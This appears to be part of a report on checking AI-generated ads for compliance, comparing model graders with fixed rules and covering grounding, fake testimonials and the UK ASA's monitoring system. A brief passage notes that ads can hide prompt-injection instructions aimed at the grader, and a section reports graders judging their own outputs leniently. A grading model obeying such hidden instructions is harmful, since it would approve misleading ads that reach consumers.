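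### Do stronger models do better?

Larger models are usually better graders, but without training on the specific policy they can still reject too many acceptable ads. In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) tested models on five new ad policies, including limits on ads that exploit anxiety about school results or appearance. More than half of the ads that GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters) flagged were acceptable. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on the new policies did far better than either.

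| Study | Task | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpura and colleagues | Bank marketing against one requirement | Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 64% | 74% |
| Ji and colleagues | Ads against new platform policies | GPT-4o, untrained | 45% | 59% |
| Ji and colleagues | Same | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 49% | 63% |
| Ji and colleagues | Same | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 80% | 84% |
| Gui and colleagues | Finding ads among Instagram posts | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the codes | 92% | 93% |

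The rows can't be read as a ranking because the tasks differ and precision depends on the base rate. Half of the Capital One pairs were violations, and 63% of the Instagram posts were ads. Recognising an ad is also easier than deciding whether it is lawful. On the Instagram task, a simple model based on word frequencies nearly matched the language models. The language models' F1 fell by more than ten points on ambiguous posts.

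A trained model can miss more violations when policies change. Tencent's model for its old policies found 86% of violations of those policies but only 44% of violations of the new ones. In a live test, the updated system reduced the rate of missed violations from 1.42% to 0.92% and the false-positive rate from 0.35% to 0.32%. These rates are much better than those in the table partly because people handled about a quarter of the ads.

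Kim and colleagues also asked eight leading models for direct verdicts on their ad images. Gemini 3.0 Pro recognised 97% of the violations, Claude Opus 4.5 85%, GPT-5.4 71% and GPT-5.4 mini 37%. Gemini had the highest F1 of the eight, at 70%, but the much smaller Gemma model reached 75% with separate questions. How a company sets up the grading may therefore matter as much as which model it chooses.

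When models were given one category's rules at a time, the best one chose exactly the right labels for 32% of the texts in *EVADE-Bench*, compared with 57% for human experts. The benchmark leaves out texts on which all the screening models agreed, so models and experts would both do better on ordinary ads. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. *EADC* (2026) tested 24 models on detecting compliance risks and found that most still struggled with the less obvious risks, though the most advanced models did not.

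Models often fail because they don't apply the rule correctly. Xu and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4o's errors on product images. In 79 of them, the model correctly identified the suspicious content but overlooked or misunderstood the relevant rule in the prompt.

### Verdicts that change

Unlike a fixed rule, a model grader may change its verdict on the same ad, because language models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's verdicts flipped in 13.3% of repeats at a temperature of 1 and in 2.8% at 0. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Small differences in how the provider's computers process each request probably cause the remaining flips. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that 2–9% of leading models' verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a question or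 added a meaningless string of characters.

A model grader can give different verdicts on the same ad, so an advertiser who resubmits a rejected ad often enough may get it accepted. The retailer can prevent this by storing the first verdict for each text and reusing it, or it can run the grader several times and take the majority verdict.

Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. If a grader wrongly accepts "Look 20 years younger" nine times out of ten, the majority of five runs will accept it 99% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this pattern in essay marking. Each model had its own tendency to be too harsh or too lenient, and repeating the run only made the wrong score more precise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score 97% of the time, but its scores for writing had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's,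 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The wording of a rule can bias a model's verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that rules in strongly moral language made a model report violations that weren't there. When the model applied a set of social media policies directly, 12.1% of its verdicts were false violations, compared with 2.0% after the researchers rewrote the rules as neutral factual questions. "Does the ad state a price?" is therefore less likely to cause this error than "Does the ad exploit vulnerable consumers?", though somebody still has to decide which facts amount to exploitation.

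### Leniency towards a model's own text

A model that grades its own ads may be too lenient. Pombal, Rei and Martins measured this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using tasks where code could establish the right answer. For each grader, they measured how often it passed outputs that had failed a requirement. They then divided the rate for the grader's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means the grader favoured its own outputs.

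Most graders had ratios above 1 on programming tasks, and GPT-5's was about 20. That figure exaggerates the problem, because GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall and wrongly passed very little work from other models. Its ratio for following written instructions was 1.5, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no bias. Some models graded their own work more harshly, as Llama 4 Maverick did with medical answers.

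Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also used medical answers, telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced favouritism by only about 8%. Pombal and colleagues had more success with a majority vote among models from five families, although some bias remained. None of these tests used ads, but using a grader from a different family than the generator is a simple precaution.

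### Miscounting, puffery and hidden instructions

Pombal and colleagues also measured how well models check things that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains commas. The 12 graders were right 81–91% of the time, which is another reason to check character limits with code.

Puffery is hard to grade because no exact test for it exists. A grader told to reject unsupported claims may reject "You'll love it", which nobody could support with evidence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) includes a rubric for social media ads that addresses this. Under the rubric, a claim is a violation only if it is concrete and material, and also clearly false, physically impossible or intended to deceive. Claiming that a charger "works with every device ever made" is a violation. "Best on the market" and "game-changer" pass as ordinary hype, unless they are presented as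 fact and contradict what is known about the product.

An advertiser could not use this rubric unchanged, because it would accept some claims that lack the evidence US law requires. For example, "Cuts your heating bill by 30%" is concrete and material, but if the product record has no figure for savings, the rubric would accept the claim because it is not clearly false.

Even with a good rubric, some claims are borderline. Tencent's researchers give the example of a tutoring ad that promises to teach the core formulas of six years of school maths in 15 days. They had one model argue that the ad broke the policy and another defend it. The second model argued that the promise was a rhetorical device, which is roughly the argument for puffery. A third model, given the policy text, judged the ad a violation because it offered anxious parents a shortcut.

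Any text a model grades can contain hidden instructions to the grader, an attack known as prompt injection. The prompt should therefore clearly mark the ad as material to judge and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it.

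## How are misleading claims detected?

A checker can find misleading claims by comparing each statement in an ad with a source that should support it, such as the product record or the landing page. Tying claims to sources is usually called grounding, and it can catch features and prices that the generator made up. But an ad can mislead even when every statement matches a source, so the checker also has to consider what the whole ad suggests to a reader.

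### Seven kinds of misleading claim

Suppose a shop sells a cordless vacuum cleaner, the Tarn V2. According to its product record, it costs £199 and runs for up to 40 minutes in low-power mode. Customers can return it free within 30 days if they haven't opened the box. The table shows seven ways a generated ad for it could mislead.

| Kind of claim | Generated text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
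| Invented attribute | "Empties itself" | The V2 has no such feature |
| Strengthened attribute | "40 minutes on every charge" | It runs that long only in low-power mode |
| Invented price or discount | "Was £249, now £199" | The shop has never charged £249 |
| Fact about the wrong product | "Washable filter" | Only the newer V3 has one |
| Implied comparison | "The one that keeps its suction" | It suggests, without evidence, that rivals lose theirs |
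| Omitted condition | "Free returns" | The box must be unopened |
| Fabricated testimonial | "'Best I've owned' – Sarah, Leeds" | Sarah does not exist |

The product features that a language model invents are often plausible because the model has learned from descriptions of many similar products. If other cordless vacuums empty themselves, the model may write that the advertised one does too.

A lack of space can cause omissions. "Free returns within 30 days if unopened" has 39 characters, nine too many for a Google headline, and the easiest way to shorten it is to drop the conditions.

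When an ad states a fact about the wrong product, the error often comes from the program that collects material for the prompt. If that program retrieves the wrong product's page, the model can copy the page accurately and still write a false ad. Amazon's ad generator had this kind of retrieval problem with "Stanley Cup", which can mean an ice hockey trophy or a drinking cup.

### Checking one claim at a time

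A grader that gives one verdict on the whole ad may overlook a false detail among several true ones. Claim-by-claim checking makes it consider each detail. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
for claim in split_into_claims(ad):          # model
    if is_puffery(claim): continue           # model
    source = find_source(claim, product_id)  # code, or search by meaning
    if not supports(source, claim):          # code for figures,
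        reject(ad, claim)                    # model for words

for claim in implied_claims(ad):             # model, reading the whole ad
    # find a source and test the claim as above
```

Take an ad for the Tarn V2 with four lines: "You'll love cleaning day", "40 minutes on every charge", "Now £199" and "Free returns".

Splitting an ad into individual claims needs a model, because claims don't always follow the punctuation. The model rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, as in "The Tarn V2 runs for 40 minutes on every charge", and quotes the words it came from. Code can then confirm that the quotation appears in the ad and that every number in the ad belongs to a claim. This matters because any claim the model misses won't be checked individually later.

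To separate puffery from factual claims, the model can identify what evidence would show a statement to be false. Nothing would disprove "You'll love cleaning day", so the checker lets it through. A boast that sounds like puffery can still make one or more factual claims. GALA's *Inside NAD 2025 Trends, Takeaways and What's Next*, a summary from a network of advertising lawyers, describes a case about the phrase "#1 Retirement Partner". The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for US advertising, found that the phrase had two reasonable interpretations, each based on a different metric. The checker should therefore test both interpretations.

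**Finding the source.** Code can look up the price and specifications by product ID. If it searches only the V2's record, it won't use the V3's washable filter to support a claim about the V2. A claim that depends on a long document, such as a test report, requires a search by meaning. Capital One's reviewer used the same kind of search to find relevant requirements.

Code can compare a price in the ad, such as £199, with the price in the source record. For claims in words, a model classifies the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. The ad should be rejected unless the source supports the claim. If the source contradicts the claim, the ad has to change, but if the source doesn't address it, someone may be able to find evidence and add it to the record.

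One useful check is to ask the model whether the source could be true and the claim false. If the source says the V2 runs for "up to 40 minutes", it might run for 40 minutes in low-power mode but only 15 at full power, so the claim "40 minutes on every charge" fails. A program that measured how similar the two sentences are would probably accept the claim, since they share most of their important words. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that "40 minutes on every charge" would support "up to 40 minutes" but not the reverse.

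**Checking the overall impression.** Finally, a model reads the ad and lists what a reasonable reader would conclude. It isn't given the product record, because a reader won't have seen it either. In this ad, "You'll love cleaning day" followed by "Free returns" suggests that customers can try the vacuum and send it back if they don't love it. The program checks that implied claim against the returns policy and rejects the ad, because the shop only takes back unopened boxes.

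Code can help detect omissions if the record lists the conditions attached to each benefit. For example, if only unopened items can be returned, a rule could require the word "unopened" in any ad that mentions returns. A model is still needed to detect missing conditions that matter only because of something else in the ad.

The last step requires the most checks for ads that Google assembles from parts. The checker can test each line's claims once, but the overall impression depends on which lines appear together. Fifteen headlines and 4 descriptions make 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs of lines, far fewer than the 32,760 full ads. Checking every pair would catch the combination above, but not an impression that takes three lines to create.

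### Two cases from *Design Your Ad*

*Design Your Ad* includes a version of this check done by people. The researchers, some of them at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, gave models a description of each product and the seller's list of selling points, and told them to write an ad using only words from the list. Reviewers then rejected any text that was hard to read or that contained a selling point not on the list, an exaggerated or false claim, or sensitive content such as violence.

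One product was a mould-resistant sealant for kitchens and bathrooms. Its list included "Resists Discoloration", and the generated ad read "Permanently Resists Discoloration". The claim is objective and the relevant entry is easy to find, so the case depends on whether the entry supports the claim. A sealant that stays white for five years resists discoloration, but not permanently. The reviewers rejected the ad as exaggerated.

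The other case is the rejected ad that changed "Smart Eye Care Mode" to "Blue Light Protection". A model grader might wrongly accept this as a paraphrase because many eye-care modes filter blue light. But this one might only dim the screen or remind a child to take a break. An automatic grader should therefore use its general knowledge to understand the words in the record, but not to fill gaps in it. If the product does filter blue light, the seller can add that to the record.

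A fixed rule could have caught both errors. The models were allowed to use only listed words, so code could reject any others, including "Permanently", "Blue", "Light" and "Protection". This rule suits JD.com's ads, many of which are little more than strings of product terms. It would be too strict for ordinary sentences, which need words such as "your" and "with". It would also miss false combinations of listed words. If a list contained "waterproof case" and "wireless earbuds", the rule would accept "waterproof earbuds".

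The researchers ran the test on 500 products. The table shows how many ads passed.

| Generator | Share of texts that passed | Texts rejected out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 99.6% | 2 |
| The researchers' model for text and images | 98.2% | 9 |
| The researchers' text-only model | 97.8% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.8% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 97.0% | 15 |

These scores combine factual accuracy with readability, so they give only an upper limit on the share of ads with unsupported claims. For Qwen2.5, that share was at most 3%. The researchers attribute some of the other models' lower scores to copying selling points without organising them, which suggests that some of the rejected ads were accurate but poorly written.

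The ranking is also uncertain. The researchers put the accuracy of their annotations at 98% or more, so up to ten of 500 verdicts could be wrong, which is more than the gap between most of the models. The task was also fairly easy, because a model that only rearranges listed phrases has fewer chances to invent something than one that writes persuasive sentences from a long web page.

Before training, the researchers also used a language model to remove examples in which the ad's text couldn't be inferred from the selling points. This applied the same test of whether the source supports the claim to the training data, so that the generator would have fewer bad examples to imitate.

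An ad can pass such a test and still leave out something important. One list, for a TCL refrigerator, included "20% National Subsidy". The generated ad repeated the phrase without mentioning whether only some buyers qualify or when the subsidy ends.

### What grounding cannot settle

Grounding depends on an accurate record. If an employee mistakenly enters the Tarn V2's battery life as 60 minutes, the checker will accept "up to 60 minutes" and reject the correct figure. The checker can reduce this risk by comparing the record with a separate source, such as the manufacturer's manual, and by rejecting facts that nobody has confirmed recently. The comparison won't catch a mistake that appears in both sources.

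A source can also be genuine but too weak for the claim. *No Substitute for Substance* (Wolin and Desai, 2026) describes NAD's review of ads for the skincare company Pretty Boy that featured a "100/100 Health Score" from a third party. A checker with access to the third party's page would presumably have found the score and approved the claim. The company's evidence included other third-party certifications, but NAD found it insufficient to support what the score and the company's before-and-after pictures conveyed.

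True claims can mislead by implying something about another company. Vrbo, a holiday rental site, advertised its properties as "host-free". GALA reports that NAD thought people could reasonably take this, in the context of the ads, to mean that hosts are always present in Airbnb rentals, which isn't necessarily so. A checker could confirm from Vrbo's records that its properties have no host on site, but the misleading implication is about Airbnb's properties, and an advertiser's product record seldom covers a competitor's. The checker would need to recognise the comparison in the last step and treat the missing evidence as a reason to reject the ad.

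A checker sometimes doesn't have the evidence behind a claim. SafelyYou sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes, and its ads described the system as "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs" and able to detect falls "with over 99% accuracy". According to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, an alert from the US law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, NAD opened an inquiry on its own initiative, as it often does with health and safety claims that consumers can't easily verify. Like those consumers, a model that reads only the company's website may find the word "proven" on several pages without seeing a study.

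An advertiser can catch some misleading claims by keeping a register that links each approved claim to its evidence. Code could then reject any ad that uses a percentage or a word such as "proven" in a claim that isn't in the register. A model could read the linked study and check that it covers the same product, setting and outcome as the ad. It is harder to judge whether the study is good enough, and for a health claim the advertiser should probably ask an expert in the field.

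### Testimonials from people who don't exist

A testimonial makes a claim about the speaker as well as the product. "'It picks up everything' – Sarah, Leeds" implies that a customer called Sarah used the vacuum and said this. A checker that compares the ad only with the vacuum's specifications might pass the quotation as puffery without testing whether Sarah is real.

AI has made it easy to create fake endorsers with faces and voices. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) cites a *New York Times* video report that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. A vice president of NAD told the publication in August that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". These claims are simpler to judge than most misleading claims, because any statement an AI persona makes about personal experience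 is false, however good the product is.

Like fraudsters, some legitimate companies use this method. *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Unlawful on several levels") (Juul, 2026), an investigation for the Danish fact-checking site TjekDet, found Danish companies whose Facebook ads used AI-generated people and invented customer stories. TjekDet showed three examples to the Danish Consumer Council, which considered all three misleading. In their defence, the companies said outside agencies had made and distributed the ads. Similar explanations didn't help Golden Vape or Phlo Clinic in the UK.

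In the United States, the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) cover fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". *The Ad Standard Monthly Update January 2026* (2026), from the law firm Simpson Thacher, reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate false reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any AI service that writes reviews or testimonials. The FTC concluded that the facts in its complaint didn't support the alleged violation. The decision applies to the toolmaker and doesn't permit advertisers to publish invented reviews.

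A label can tell viewers that the person giving a testimonial is artificial, but the story still doesn't come from a real customer. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, distinguishes a synthetic performer, an artificial character who doesn't resemble any real person, from a digital replica, which depicts an actual person and may put them in a false context. A New York law on synthetic performers in ads took effect on 9 June 2026.

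A checker can't rely on AI-generated ads being labeled. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI-generated media. The study examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged one file in 11 as containing AI media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it. Some flags may have been wrong, but not nearly enough to explain why almost none of the files had a disclosure. Most of the flagged files were probably not testimonials, since brands also use AI for scenery and product shots.

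For text ads, the safest method is to stop the generator from writing testimonials. The advertiser can store genuine reviews with IDs and have the model write a placeholder such as `{review:1482}`, which code replaces with the customer's exact words. A fixed rule can then reject any other text in quotation marks. A model grader is still useful for catching testimonials without quotation marks, such as "I finally sleep through the night". Genuine reviews also need checking, because a customer can make a medical claim that the advertiser has no evidence for.

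### How regulators search for misleading ads

Regulators use similar methods on ads that are already public. The UK's ASA built its Active Ad Monitoring system to do this. According to an ASA briefing note, the system captures ads from social media, search results and websites. Machine learning models, including language models, then pick out those that are relevant to an issue or likely to break a rule. Each week, ASA staff receive a list of these ads with explanations of the possible problems, and they decide what to do.

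The system scanned 28 million ads in 2024, ten times as many as the year before. The ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* puts the figure for 2025 at 59.6 million. The *Annual Report 2025*, from the ASA and the committees that write the UK advertising codes, says the scans contributed to 36 projects on subjects such as environmental claims, cosmetic surgery and weight-loss injections. Companies amended or removed 22,383 ads that year because of the ASA's work as a whole, which includes responding to public complaints. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* (2026) wrongly credits the system with all of these. It also links the system to 68 formal rulings, 23% of those the ASA published.

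The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes the most detailed public test, a trial on alcohol advertising. The ASA collected about 6,000 ads from one month and gave each ad's text and images to a language model. The prompt contained the alcohol rules, examples from earlier rulings and the principles that ASA experts apply to such ads. Experts reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of the rest, to estimate how many problems it missed. Precision was about 40% and recall about 65%.

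The model did well on definite rules and less well on rules that require judgment. It caught at least one implied claim that a word list would probably miss. UK rules prohibit claims about weight control in alcohol ads, and the model flagged a drink described as "Gentle on the Waistline", as did the experts. It also flagged "The night of your life" in an alcohol ad with a cartoon animal and flying underwear, partly because the phrase implied that alcohol was the key to an exceptional experience. In a theme park ad, the same words would be puffery. The experts placed the alcohol ad in a grey area that needed further investigation.

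About 4% of the ads for alcoholic drinks were either very likely non-compliant or borderline. At the trial's precision and recall, the model would flag about 65 of every 1,000 alcohol ads. Of those 65, 26 would have a possible problem and 39 would not. The model would miss another 14 ads with a possible problem. It is useful to a regulator, whose staff can read 65 ads instead of 1,000. But an advertiser that used it to block ads automatically would block more acceptable ads than ads with a possible problem.

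Omissions were much more common in ads for alcohol-free drinks, which the ASA assessed separately. About 48% had potential problems, almost all because the ad didn't clearly state the drink's alcohol content. The rules require a prominent statement because "alcohol-free" drinks can contain up to 0.5% alcohol, and some people need to avoid even that. This omission is easier to detect than most, since the requirement applies to every such ad. Code could search for a percentage followed by "ABV" (alcohol by volume), and a model could then judge whether the statement is prominent enough.

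An ad can also fail to disclose that it is an ad. In a study the ASA and CAP published in May 2025, the monitoring system captured 50,000 pieces of content from UK influencers on Instagram and TikTok, and experts checked a sample of the ads it flagged. About 57% followed the disclosure rules, up from 35% in 2021. Another 9% used unclear labels, and 34% had no disclosure.

The ASA also uses the system to see whether advertisers change their behaviour after a ruling. In 2023 it ruled against airlines that had described flights in terms such as "sustainable" and "eco-friendly". It later monitored about 140,000 ads and found five that were clearly non-compliant, according to its briefing note. The true number could be higher because the models may have missed some, but these claims are relatively easy to find by their vocabulary. A claim such as "99% accuracy" is harder to check because the system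 captures the ad but not the advertiser's evidence.

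## What does each method catch that the other misses?

Fixed rules and model graders tend to make mistakes on different ads, so using both can catch more violations than using either alone. But a checker that rejects every ad that either method flags will also reject every ad that either one flags by mistake.

### Eight headlines for one pair of headphones

Suppose a shop sells the Pell 3, a pair of wireless headphones. The product record lists a battery life of up to 30 hours, a built-in microphone, and resistance to splashes but not to immersion. The shop gives nothing away with the headphones, and its policy prohibits ads that offer free gifts. Three fixed rules check each headline:

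```
width(headline) <= 30
not search(r"\bfree\b", headline.lower())
all(h == record.battery_hours for h in find_hours(headline))
```

The grader receives the policy, the product record and the headline. In the table, the fixed-rule verdicts follow from the code. The grader's verdicts illustrate typical errors and are not the output of a real model.

| Headline | Does it break a requirement? | Fixed rules | Model grader (illustrative) |
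|---|---|---|---|
| "Comfortable wireless headphones" | Yes, it has 31 characters | Reject | Accept (missed violation) |
| "Free case with every pair" | Yes, it offers a gift | Reject | Reject |
| "Get a case at no extra cost" | Yes, it makes the same offer | Accept (missed violation) | Reject |
| "Hands-free calls on the move" | No | Reject (false rejection) | Accept |
| "Waterproof headphones" | Yes, they only resist splashes | Accept (missed violation) | Reject |
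| "Up to 40 hours per charge" | Yes, the record says 30 | Reject | Reject |
| "Make Mondays sound amazing" | No, this is puffery | Accept | Reject (false rejection) |
| "Up to 30 hours per charge" | No | Accept | Accept |

The rules catch three of the five violations and the grader catches four. Together they catch all five, but they also reject two of the three acceptable headlines.

The shop can correct some of these errors once somebody notices them. It can exempt "hands-free" from the ban and add an example of acceptable puffery to the grader's prompt. Developers can also use the grader's verdicts to decide which new rules to write. For example, they can ban "waterproof" for any product whose record lists only splash resistance, and code will then catch every ad for those products that uses the word. But the new rule would still accept "Swim to your favourite songs", which makes the same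 false claim in other words.

Both methods catch the wrong battery figure because both check it against the record, but the rule would miss a figure written in words, as in "Play for almost two full days".

### Exact rules and stand-ins

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common engineering advice to use a deterministic check, such as a fixed rule, wherever one exists, because persuasive writing can't change the result. It recommends a model grader only for criteria that can't be verified mechanically.

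This is good advice for the character limit, because the rule and the requirement are identical. The ban on "free" is just as deterministic, but the actual requirement is that the ad must not offer a gift. The rule will therefore wrongly reject "Hands-free calls on the move" every time.

Even a rule that only counts things may not count what it is meant to. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes an audit of the code that checked its models' answers. The code that counted sentences split the text at every full stop, including those inside blocks of computer code, so it could count eight sentences in an answer with five. In the audit, the code for ten of the 30 types of constraint had no such errors. An advertiser that allows at most two sentences and counts them by splitting text at full stops would wrongly reject "Now £89.50. Order today." because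 the rule would count three.

It is harder to predict which way a grader will err. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether 6,011 model responses followed each part of their instructions, then gave 22 graders the same task. The best grader, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched people at recognising requirements that a response had met, with an F1 score of 91% against 92%. It did less well at recognising violations, with 68% against people's 74%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 30% on violations. Subjective requirements, such as those about style, were harder to verify than objective ones.

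A high overall score can hide a model grader's weakness at spotting unmet requirements. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 653 requirements, 85% of which the responses fully met. Graders with strong overall results were not equally reliable on the rarer cases, where a response had broken a requirement or only partly met it.

*SEQUOR* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with all four candidate graders better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. Two models had written the test answers as known examples of compliance or violation, so the violations may have been more obvious than those in *IF-RewardBench*, where models were trying to follow the instructions. An advertiser therefore has to measure missed violations and false rejections separately, on its own ads, to learn whether a grader is too lenient or too strict.

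### Google's text guidelines

Google's text guidelines feature offers advertisers both kinds of check. Google announced it in September 2025 (PPC Land, *Google introduces text guidelines for AI powered advertising campaigns*) and opened it to advertisers worldwide in February 2026 (Grover, 2026, *We’re expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally*). Each campaign can have up to 25 term exclusions and 40 messaging restrictions. Google limits each exclusion to 30 characters and, according to Adalysis, each restriction to 300.

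For the headphones, the shop could exclude the term "waterproof" and add the restriction "Don't imply that the headphones can go underwater, e.g. 'Swim to your favourite songs'". Google recommends including an example like this. In a German ad, the exclusion wouldn't catch "wasserdicht" ("waterproof"), but the restriction still could.

Excluding "$" doesn't keep out prices, perhaps because the exclusion matches whole terms and "$50" is a different term. Google instead advises advertisers to write the restriction "Don't generate assets with prices". Blocking discounts would also use up the 25 exclusions quickly, since an advertiser would have to list "bundle", "2 for 1" and many other variants.

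Restrictions need careful wording. Google gives examples that don't work well:

- "My ads should bring joy" is too vague and subjective.
- "If possible, talk about the ingredients of our chocolates" fails because the model can only follow firm requirements.
- "Don't include any pricing information" may also remove promotions and savings, so an advertiser who only wants to keep out specific prices should say so.

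Google also recommends a separate restriction for each requirement. New guidelines apply to lines Google has already generated, so one poorly framed restriction can remove many good lines that have run for months and make the campaign less effective.

Advertisers can now see some of the effects of their guidelines in advance. *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a preview of up to ten generated headlines and descriptions, filtered by the advertiser's guidelines. If the guidelines block every line, Google prompts the advertiser to loosen them. A restriction that blocks most of the good lines but leaves a few would not trigger that prompt.

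Ten lines are also too few to reveal rare violations reliably. If 3% of the lines that pass the filter break the policy, a preview of ten will contain no violations about 74% of the time (0.97^10).

Adalysis suggests a more demanding test, in which the advertiser asks Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, for 50 headlines and then for highly promotional or clickbait versions. The advertiser writes restrictions against the unacceptable results and repeats the requests to see whether the restrictions work. The test produces violations that a small sample of ordinary ads might not contain. But Gemini may not behave exactly like Google's ad generator, so the advertiser still has to review the generator's ads.

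Text guidelines cover only text that Google generates. If the shop writes headlines with another language model and uploads them, neither the exclusions nor the restrictions apply. Google still reviews those headlines against its advertising policies, but the shop has to enforce its own rule about free gifts.

There is little public evidence on how well the feature works. Grover reports that the carmaker BYD gained 24% more leads at 26% lower cost while using these controls in AI Max. Those figures measure marketing results, and the announcement doesn't include the share of violations that the guidelines missed or the share of good lines they removed.

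### Does adding code to a grader help?

Two studies have measured the effect of combining code with a model grader. Both test whether text follows general writing instructions, not whether ads comply with policy, so they are better evidence about this combined design than about the error rates an advertiser should expect.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) divided instructions into hard constraints, which code can check, and soft constraints, which need judgment. Length, format and required keywords were hard, and everything else, including style and content, was soft. They first tested each method by having it choose which of two responses followed the instructions better. The table shows how often each method chose correctly, by the kind of constraint the worse response had broken. The model grader was QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason before answering.

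| Method | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Grader only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, grader for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing between two responses would be right half the time, so the low scores probably mean that ties counted as errors. Code that checks only length and keywords, for example, will often find a tie between a formal response and a casual one. Combining the two methods worked about as well as the better method in each column, which is the main argument for dividing the work between them.

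Peng and colleagues then trained a model by reinforcement learning, using the checks as the reward. In an ablation, they repeated the training with parts of the checker removed. The table shows scores on three tests of instruction following. IFEval contains only constraints that code can verify, Multi-IF uses conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
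|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| Code for hard, grader for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Grader for both | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| Grader for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |

The full combination had the best scores on IFEval and Multi-IF, but on CFBench the model did slightly better when training ignored the hard constraints. Training with code alone made the model worse on CFBench than it was before training. This may be partly because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so most constraints went unchecked.

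Having QwQ-32B check every constraint, without code, lowered scores by only about three points in the first two columns for each test. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason in the same way, lowered scores on IFEval by more than seven points, even though code still checked the hard constraints. Using a weak grader can therefore lower scores more than removing the code checks.

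Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, found a larger benefit from code. In their system, a model first lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula for how they fit together. It labels each constraint as logical or semantic. For a logical constraint, such as a word count, it writes a short Python program, and for a semantic one, such as a positive tone, it writes a grading prompt. A solver, which is software that evaluates logical formulas exactly, then combines the results into one verdict.

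The test used 820 pieces of writing, of which 429 broke their instructions and 391 followed them. Every method in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Missed violations (of 429) | False rejections (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| One verdict, with an automatically improved prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Debate between three roles | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
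| Model checks each constraint, solver combines | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| Full system, with code for logical constraints | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The improved prompt reduced missed violations but rejected nearly half of the acceptable texts. Adding code to the constraint-by-constraint version reduced both missed violations and false rejections, because the code replaced the model on the constraints the model handled poorly, such as word counts. If the system had kept the model's word-count check and rejected any text that failed either check, the model's false rejections would have remained.

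Advertising images show a similar effect. Kim and colleagues' system uses models to answer small factual questions and code to combine the answers. It raised recall from 57.5% to 69.8%. Precision, calculated from the recall and F1 scores, rose from about 57% to about 81%.

In all 23 violations that Su and colleagues' system missed, GPT-4.1 had changed the text when passing it to the checking program, and the changed version complied. An ad checker can avoid this by having ordinary code send the stored ad directly to each rule. Of the system's 18 false rejections, 12 were wrong judgments about semantic constraints.

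The design also lowered the F1 score of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, from 67% for a single verdict to 37% for the full system. The model put at least one constraint in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 instructions. Sometimes it then tried to check a text's topic by searching for a keyword such as "education". An advertiser's policy changes less often than the instructions in this test, so people can decide in advance which requirements to check with code and write that code themselves.

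Code would probably help less with ads than it did in the test. The test had eight types of logical constraint and only two semantic ones, tone and topic, which the researchers chose because they are among the least subjective. An advertising policy contains many requirements about implied claims, and code can't replace the grader for those.

### Rejecting when either check objects

The simplest combined checker runs both methods on every ad and rejects the ad if either one finds a violation, so it misses a violation only when both methods miss it.

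Suppose the fixed rules miss 60% of violations and the grader misses 20%. If their errors are independent, meaning the grader is equally likely to miss a violation whether or not the rules catch it, the combined checker misses 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. If the grader misses only violations that the rules also miss, the combined checker misses 20%, the same as the grader alone.

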